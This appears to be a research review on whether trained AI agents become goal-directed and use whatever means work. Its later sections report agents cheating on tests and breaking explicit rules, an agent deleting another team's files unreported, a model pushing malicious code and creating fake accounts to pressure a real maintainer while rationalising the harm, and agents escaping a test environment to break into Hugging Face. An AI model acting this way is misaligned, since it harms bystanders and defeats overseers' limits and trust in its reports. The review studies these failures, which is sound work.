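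Miller and colleagues go further, arguing that if agents can partly observe one another's utility functions, each has a reason to adopt one that makes it easier to trust and harder to blackmail. They suggest that in very competitive environments, advanced AI systems might end up with nearly the same utility function. This pressure would shape ends as well as means, but it would favour ends that help in bargaining, which need not be good ones. It also requires agents that already plan well, so it can't explain how AI systems would become instrumentally rational in the first place.

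Self-modification of this kind has little to do with how developers make current language models, because a model doesn't normally choose the changes to its own network. Developers do use models to write code and training data for later models, which could pass on a model's faults as easily as remove them. But people still choose most of the tasks and tests that shape the new model, so what they reward matters more than the old model's preferences about its successor.

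### Training

Training can produce a planner that nobody programmed, which researchers call a learned optimiser or inner optimiser. Training may find simple solutions more easily than complicated ones, and the simplest solution to a complex enough task may be a process that pursues a goal. Krueger considers this the strongest argument for a special case of his thesis.

Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a town with 1,000 addresses. Memorising a route from each address to every other would mean storing 999,000 routes, and closing one road could make many of them useless. A street map and a method for finding the shortest path would take up much less space, and the robot could cross out the closed road and plan again. If training includes enough addresses and road closures, a network of limited size will probably do better with something like the map and the method. In a village with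 ten addresses and no closures, the robot could memorise all 90 routes.

So whether training produces a planner depends partly on how varied the tasks are. It also depends on what the training algorithm gives the system credit for, which helps explain why the program that labels cats and dogs doesn't tamper with its test photos. In supervised learning, the algorithm compares each answer with the correct label and adjusts the network to give a better answer for that photo. If an answer somehow made the next photo easier to label, the algorithm would not reinforce the answer for that effect.

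Reinforcement learning usually gives an action credit for what happens later in the task. If an agent raised its score by interfering with the test, training would make it more likely to do so again. Training can also remove money pumps, even if no seller ever notices them. If developers score a purchasing agent on how much money it has left, the agent loses three dollars each time it goes round the cycle, so training will tend to break the cycle. But training has less effect on cycles that never come up in training, and if each training task ends after an hour, the agent gets no direct credit for planning beyond that hour.

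Developers of language models use both kinds of training. Predicting the next piece of text resembles supervised learning, and this training doesn't reward the model for making later text easier to predict. The model may still learn something about planning, because people write about pursuing goals. Working out what would serve the purpose of a chess player or a burglar in a story helps the model predict what they will do next. This teaches the model to reason about how to achieve goals, but doesn't necessarily give it goals of its own.

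Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research estimated that training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader thought the real cost was ten or a hundred times higher. Even then, a large company could let a model try many such tasks hundreds of times and reinforce whatever worked.

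Rewarding models for results is the most direct pressure towards instrumental rationality in current training, and it doesn't depend on a proof that rational agents maximise expected utility. It can also reinforce means that the developers would reject. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concerns a 2026 intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that the main one responsible was a highly capable model it had used only for internal research. The incident fits the hypothesis that rewarding results makes models persistent in finding means. It is weaker evidence that they contain learned optimisers, since a model might instead have learned many habits that happen to work on hard tasks. A test like the closed road would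 help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Demand

Developers choose these training methods largely because people want things done. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on Krueger's post that he had not seen anyone argue for convergent rationality as Krueger described it. As he understood the usual worry, people have goals such as curing Alzheimer's disease, and the best way to achieve a goal is generally to build an agent that searches for ways to do so. Even if some developers agreed not to build such agents, it would be hard to get everyone to refrain forever. Krueger replied that he considered these incentives a larger source of risk than convergent rationality.

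Different evidence could disprove the two predictions. If demand makes systems more rational, developers who wanted a capable system without goals could in principle build one, but if capability itself does, they might fail despite their best efforts.

Shah also expects superintelligent AI to be goal-directed by default for economic reasons, but he thinks people could build it differently, because they need the human and the AI to achieve a goal together, which doesn't require the AI to have a goal of its own. Google Maps, for example, is very good at finding routes, but the driver chooses the destination and does the driving. Shah suggests more powerful systems could work in similar ways. One AI service might spend an hour planning and another might carry out the next step, with neither optimising over the long term. Or an assistant could follow instructions with enough common sense to know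 that its user doesn't want to be stopped from changing them.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that goal-directed agents are efficient "for free", whereas designers of alternatives have to make them both efficient and safe. Competition might then make the alternatives more goal-directed anyway. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped that developers could come to see this. But a developer who ignores the danger can collect the profits while everyone else shares the risk, so persuading most developers might not be enough. Companies already sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, as one would expect if Dai is right.

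However, customers want an agent to use only means they find acceptable. Someone who asks for a cheap flight wants the agent to compare airlines, try different dates and perhaps wait for a sale, but not to pay with a stranger's credit card, even if that would be cheaper. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train agents to be good at finding acceptable means and to reject the rest. But if customers and developers can see only the price of the ticket, and not how the agent got it, they may reward an agent that used unacceptable means.

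Demand doesn't have to come from most customers to matter. Abram Demski, another researcher who commented on Krueger's post, pointed out that even if one advanced system never became an agent, somebody could apply the same technology to reinforcement learning or ask the system to imitate an agent. He thought anyone whose safety plan depended on AI systems not becoming more rational should have quite strong arguments that they wouldn't, or a technical way to prevent it.

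## How far language-model agents use the means they have

AI systems can fail a task because they lack an ability or because they have it and don't use it. Only the second kind of failure can be instrumentally irrational. Similarly, a student who fails an exam may have been irrational if she never opened the book, but not if she studied as well as she could. A low benchmark score can result from either kind of failure, so it is poor evidence of how well a model uses the means it has to achieve its goals.

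### Using an ability in a larger task

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use − random)

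"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the best result we can expect from an agent with the model's abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 14 cm, the model could reach 18 cm with full use of its abilities, and it averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14) = 0.75. A weaker model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

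In the experiment, each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could find out its height only by taking measurements with a typical error of 10 per cent. It had the information that measuring a block repeatedly would give a better estimate. Repeated measurement matters when blocks are similar in height. If one is 10 cm high and another is 9.5 cm, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to about 14 per cent. To estimate how well the model would do if it made full use of its ability to estimate heights, the researchers gave it the sole task of estimating a block's height, then simulated the towers it would have built with equally good estimates in the larger task.

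In the first of the three other main tasks, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third was the same as the second, except that the model didn't know the heights. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task and three, four or five blocks.

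Most models did not make full use of the means they had, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model.

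Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did worse than they predicted it would if it fully used its abilities.

The missing measurements may not have been a failure of instrumental rationality. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model with those aims might reasonably accept a shorter tower to save time. The score measures how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, which may not be its only goal. A higher score also isn't always better, since a model could raise its score by cheating.

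The method also relies on the assumption that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model took only one measurement even when measuring was its whole task, the researchers would conclude that it was bad at measuring, and it could then score 1 while taking only one measurement in the larger task. They argue that their results support the assumption, because the models took more measurements in the small task.

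*GDM paper*, a short commentary on the study, objects that the test is too easy. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent and GPT-4 over 70 per cent, so the test could not show whether later models are more goal-directed. The test also works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts. These are good reasons not to use the scores to predict what newer models will do, since all eight models tested date from early 2025 or before. But the high scores do show that by early 2025 the best models used nearly all of their measured ability on simple tasks.

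### Acting on faulty beliefs

An agent with false beliefs can fail even if it takes the means it believes are best. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, a complete grid of walls and open squares as text and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time. They then compared its moves with the shortest routes.

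On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was heading for the goal and had not just learned a few fixed routes, much as the delivery robot's detour was evidence that its goal was to deliver the parcel.

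The model also handled intermediate steps well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, so that the key served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

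To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. This decoder identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. The positions it gave for the model and the goal were imprecise, but on average they were within two squares of the true ones. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map.

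So false beliefs may explain many of the model's mistakes, though this figure probably overstates how many. With only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look sensible by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, which suggests that the decoder missed some of the model's information about the grid.

### The gap between knowing and doing

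A model can also have the right beliefs and not act on them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They estimated where it believed it was and how much it valued each position, then calculated how much worse its move was than the best move given those beliefs and values. This shortfall averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning first, and 0.268 when it could reason.

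The decoders identified the model's position in the grid less accurately after reasoning than before, so reasoning seems to have helped the model act on what it had already taken in, rather than giving it a clearer picture of the grid. However, the values the researchers inferred from the model's moves predicted only 29.2 per cent of its new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right. In three individual cases, which are easier to interpret, the model chose to move in a certain direction even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that a wall blocked its way.

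The model's choices were also easy to sway. The researchers interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. Even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95 per cent, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of all cases.

Researchers often call such failures the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a task in which a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The model first calculates a score for each option, which is higher for options that have given high rewards and for options it has rarely tried. It then has to choose the option with the highest score. The gap appears when a model calculates the scores correctly but chooses a different option.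 According to Deb and Krishnan, whose own experiment appears below, models in this study reasoned correctly in 87 per cent of decisions but still tended to choose the best option they had already tried over the better one they had just identified.

Training can narrow the gap between reasoning correctly and acting on that reasoning. *PaperGuide* (2026) trained a small model to read scientific papers more efficiently and then gave it a similar task. The model acted on its correct reasoning 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size. But its reasoning was correct in only 16.5 per cent of steps, so most of its failures were in the reasoning itself.

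Some knowing-doing gaps are due to missing abilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can write a correct program for solving a problem but make mistakes when they carry out its steps themselves, and notes that they can get around this by running the program on a computer. A model that knows it can run the program but still works through the steps itself is more plausibly failing to use its means.

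The knowing-doing gap also takes several forms. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that this gap was the main source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. Sometimes a system had all the relevant facts but failed to combine them, sometimes an irrelevant cue distracted it, and sometimes it chose the wrong next step. The useless key looks like an irrelevant cue. On simulated household tasks, telling one system its next subgoal improved its score by 16 points, which no number of extra facts could do.

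Newer models have similar problems over longer periods. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four of them manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from unreliable signs. Each week they wrote down what they thought was happening and then placed an order.

The researchers scored each run on a scale set by two reference strategies. A simple ordering rule that ignores the signs scores 0, and a program that calculates probabilities from them scores 1. In one run, the rule spent $9,101, the program spent $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gave Claude a score of (9,101 − 8,539) ÷ (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26.

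| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average score | Correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse than the rule that ignored the signs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion but still counted 104 units stuck behind it as stock on the way. It ordered nothing even though its shelves had been empty for two weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It paid for air freight, ordered far more than it needed, and was still paying to hold the stock after the canal reopened.

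The rate at which stock ran out is a poor measure of the gap, because the weeks with the most noticeable problems were also the hardest to manage, and a model can keep its shelves full by overspending. The overall scores are better evidence that noticing a problem was not enough, but they don't show that the models could have placed better orders. Planning an order under uncertainty is a separate skill, and the reference program had the advantage of knowing the true probability of each kind of problem. Showing that the models had an ability they weren't using would require testing their planning separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with measuring.

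### Whether errors are consistent

A capable agent that pursued the wrong end would presumably tend to fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail like this or more erratically. They put the same question to a model many times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the target, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

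error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the target is 10. If a model answers 7 and 7, its average is 7, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. If it answers 7 and 13, its average is 10, so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The total error is 9 in both cases, but error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

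The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

Error-incoherence increased as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had higher error-incoherence. This is better evidence, but the pattern might still come from the questions. If a short argument can support only one answer to a question and long arguments can support several, longer reasoning will go with more varied answers in any model.

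Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

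Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are likely not to serve any stable goal. In a revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and the incoherence of errors inconsistent, but still think that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

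*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with using error-incoherence for multiple-choice questions. Error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. If a model is right eight times out of nine, one answer differs and one is wrong, so its score is 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once, one answer differs and eight are wrong, so its score is only 0.125.

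This can make larger models look less coherent just because they are more accurate. Imagine giving two models 100 questions, ten times each:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 50 | 10 |
| Other questions | 50, right 8 times in 10 | 90, right 9 times in 10 |
| Answers that differ from its most common answer | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 190 |
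| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The large model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. These results seriously weaken the evidence that larger models are less coherent on hard questions, but they do not directly address the finding about longer reasoning.

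Variation in a model's answers may not be good evidence about how it pursues goals. A model can make consistent errors without having a wrong goal. For example, a model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will get the same question wrong every time. An agent with a stable goal can also vary its behaviour, as a footballer does by shooting penalties to different sides to improve the chance of scoring. Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how often errors occur. A system that fails once in a million attempts, in a different way each time, has an error-incoherence close to 1 even though it achieves its goal almost every time.

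We would expect a model with a stable unwanted goal to fail consistently on tests that let it pursue that goal, so erratic failures are some evidence against such a goal. But few exam questions provide that opportunity, and a model hiding its goal would try to answer them correctly.

Graham and colleagues also tested whether newer models contradict themselves. They point out that a model can vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4o compared options of the kind used to infer models' values, and it chose a neutral option every time one was offered. Some of the preferences researchers have attributed to models may therefore result from forcing them to choose.

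To reduce these problems, they wrote 175 clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously good answer, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models further trained on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, contradicted themselves much more. The test was deliberately lenient, and stating a consistent view is easier than acting on it for 26 weeks. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models have no stable dispositions.

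### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has a goal and separate machinery that could serve any goal, like a chess program whose scoring formula programmers can replace without changing its search. A messily goal-directed system acts from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are ends and which are means or beliefs. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, and can also take a cookie from a jar without having decided to.

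The models in these studies also seem to fall between rigid habit and consistent instrumental rationality. GPT-OSS-20B found its way through rotated grids and fetched a key when it needed one, which a few rigid habits would not explain, but it also went after keys it had no use for. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take repeated measurements and wrote that it probably should, but it did not reliably do so.

More capable models may not be much cleaner. Varied tasks favour planning, as they did for the delivery robot in the town with 1,000 addresses. But Carlsmith argues that pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of situations favours habits. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in another market. Developers train models on a wide range of tasks but also want them to be fast and cheap, so both pressures are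 likely to continue.

Messiness also makes it harder to separate skill from ends. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job less well because his compassion interferes. If AI systems are similar, a model that performs a task only as a means to something else may do it worse than one that values the task itself. An agent with bad ends could still be highly capable, but we couldn't assume it would be equally good at everything.

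Carlsmith does not find messiness especially reassuring, since people are messy and still seek power. An agent can pursue a harmful end for a long time without perfectly coherent preferences. Many forgetful politicians, for example, have held on to office for decades.

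## Whether trained agents take whatever means work

An agent can cheat without having perfectly coherent preferences, because it only has to notice a shortcut and take it. If, by default, AI agents take whatever means are effective, and restraint is something developers add, we should expect an agent to use forbidden means whenever they work better than permitted ones, unless its training stops it. For example, we should expect an agent asked for a cheap flight to try a stranger's credit card if nobody has trained it not to.

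The exception for training makes the prediction hard to test. The leading developers all train their models to respect some limits, so although cheating seems to confirm the prediction, its absence may reflect that training. We can learn more by studying when restraint fails and what strengthens or weakens it.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as interfering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstepping a limit the agent ought to respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted 9,100 MB that another team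 was still using and finished without reporting this.

Some of the rates below come from the tracker, and others come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
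| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The models that cheat least are among the most capable, so capability alone does not make an agent cheat. But strong models may cheat less because they can do the task honestly, rather than because they are more restrained. A weak model might also miss a shortcut that a stronger one would find. Separating ability from restraint would require testing models on some tasks that all of them could do honestly and others that none could.

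A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still recognise one as a test.

Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating may be carelessness. The agent that deleted the other team's files may not have checked whether anyone needed them. Deleting them was a good choice if its goal was only to free up space, but a bad one if its goal was to help the company. A high cheating rate could therefore come from an agent that is very good at getting a high score or from one that is bad at doing what its user wants.

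### Breaking explicit rules

The evidence is clearer when someone has told the agent what it may not do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges. The models were supposed to solve each challenge themselves, but many searched the internet for published solutions or looked for the answer in the test's own files. With no instruction against cheating, they passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. Cheating therefore accounted for

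(41.5 − 26.1) ÷ 41.5 ≈ 37 per cent of the passes.

Kouremetis then tried a short instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, and a stricter one that listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Even under the stricter instruction, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four models cheated more than before.

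The fall suggests that much of the original cheating was not very determined. A person with an internet connection and no instructions might also look up the answer. The remaining cheating fits the prediction better, especially because it shifted from web searches towards the test's own systems. The agents may have looked for another way when one was closed, as the delivery robot did at a closed road, or the ban may simply have worked better against web searches.

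The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five models for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cases. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong in less than half of cases.

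Agents sometimes break rules they have recognised. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In a July 2026 test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that in the worst of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world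 harm resulted.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* says it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also had not told the models not to manipulate people. It said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

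In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it thought they were a simulated character in the exercise. They replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During a long task, a model periodically continues from a condensed summary of its notes. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

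About four additions were enough for Mythos 5, when asked, to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The additions made no difference when it was allowed to carry on. Even with all 16, it continued preparing or attempting the attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 replays. The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, even though the facts that would justify it had none. The model may have treated the prohibition as an order or, since these summaries normally record its own earlier work, as a decision it had already made.

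Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often went on with the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

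This resembles the gap between knowing and doing, but the model that ordered no stock while its shelves were empty failed to use what it knew to reach its goal, whereas Mythos 5 kept pursuing its goal without using what it knew about the harm. Mythos 5 may not have judged the attack to be wrong until someone asked, in which case it was not overriding that judgement when it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

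When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. It took the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that someone had planted the project as bait, although many programmers use such assistants. It also concluded that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never require an attack on a bystander, which assumes that the exercise required the attack.

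Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusions let them finish the task, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the relevant details of Anthropic's training.

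If they are right, the pressure to find effective means affected the model's beliefs as well as its actions. The model was like the student who makes her attitudes coherent by talking herself out of the belief that she needs to study. The excuses are also some evidence that the model was disposed against harming people, since an agent without that disposition would not need to explain the harm away. But the model could have learned to produce excuses because they satisfied whoever was scoring its reasoning.

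### Why some models held back

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They then examined the models' reasoning to find out why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
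| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical difficulties. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might have attacked. The researchers suggest that this could partly explain why Mythos 5 made more attempts than the less capable Opus 4.8, and why the rate also rose with capability across the three OpenAI models. (The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153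 of 200 runs.)

The Claude models newer than Mythos 5 do not follow this pattern, since they almost never attacked. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. AISI's researchers do not think they can tell how much of the improvement comes from this awareness. If the newer models hold back mainly when they suspect a test, their low attack rates are poor evidence of how they would behave in real use.

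Suspecting a simulation can also make a model more willing to attack. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought no real person would be affected, in which case the 32 per cent figure overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. The result is still relevant because models sometimes suspect a simulation during real work too. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that a real maintainer was simulated.

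### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also took place in July 2026. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the company's systems while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

This is weak evidence of instrumental convergence, in which agents with many different goals pursue the same means. Access to other people's computers would help with a great many goals, and OpenAI had not given the agents the goal of getting it. But the agents broke in to look for the answers to one test, which gives us little reason to think that agents with other goals would do the same, just as a burglar who breaks into a house to steal a painting gives us little reason to think that people with other goals would break into houses.

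The evidence for convergence would be stronger if agents with unrelated tasks all sought the same kind of access, or kept it after they no longer needed it. AISI's researchers list incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models. But several of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, where the agent is supposed to be good at breaking into systems.

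The incident better supports the more modest claim that, when permitted means are not enough, agents trained to get results may use means their developers would reject. The attack on the software maintainer also supports this claim, since Mythos 5's task had no apparent solution.

### Added restraint and learned restraint

One interpretation of these results is that a trained agent has a core that looks for effective means to its ends, and restraint is a separate addition that limits which means it uses. On this view, we should predict by default that an agent will use whatever means work, and every failure of restraint reveals the core.

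Another view is that training produces skill and restraint together. People who write about booking flights mostly describe comparing airlines and changing dates, and seldom recommend using a stolen credit card, so a model trained on their writing learns a way of booking flights that already leaves out most forbidden means. Later rewards can strengthen or weaken this restraint. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes its tests will practise honest repairs if the tests are hard to fool and shortcuts if they are easy to fool. On this view, neither ruthlessness nor restraint is the default, and what to expect depends on the training text and the rewards.

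Both readings can explain most of the evidence so far. If restraint is an addition, it should fail where developers have trained it least, such as on long, difficult tasks, and models that gain skill without gaining restraint should use forbidden means more often. Mythos 5's replays and the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra fit this. But a model that learned to answer questions about harm in one kind of training and to finish hard tasks in another might also condemn an attack when asked about it and carry it out during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions.

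The two readings differ more clearly about what a change in training would do. Suppose developers reward a model only for results, on tasks where no shortcut can fool the scorer, and don't train it separately in restraint. They then give it a new task with an easy shortcut. If models learn restraint separately from skill, this model should take the shortcut once it finds that the shortcut works. If they learn the two together, it should often do the task without the shortcut, because that is how it learned to do such tasks.

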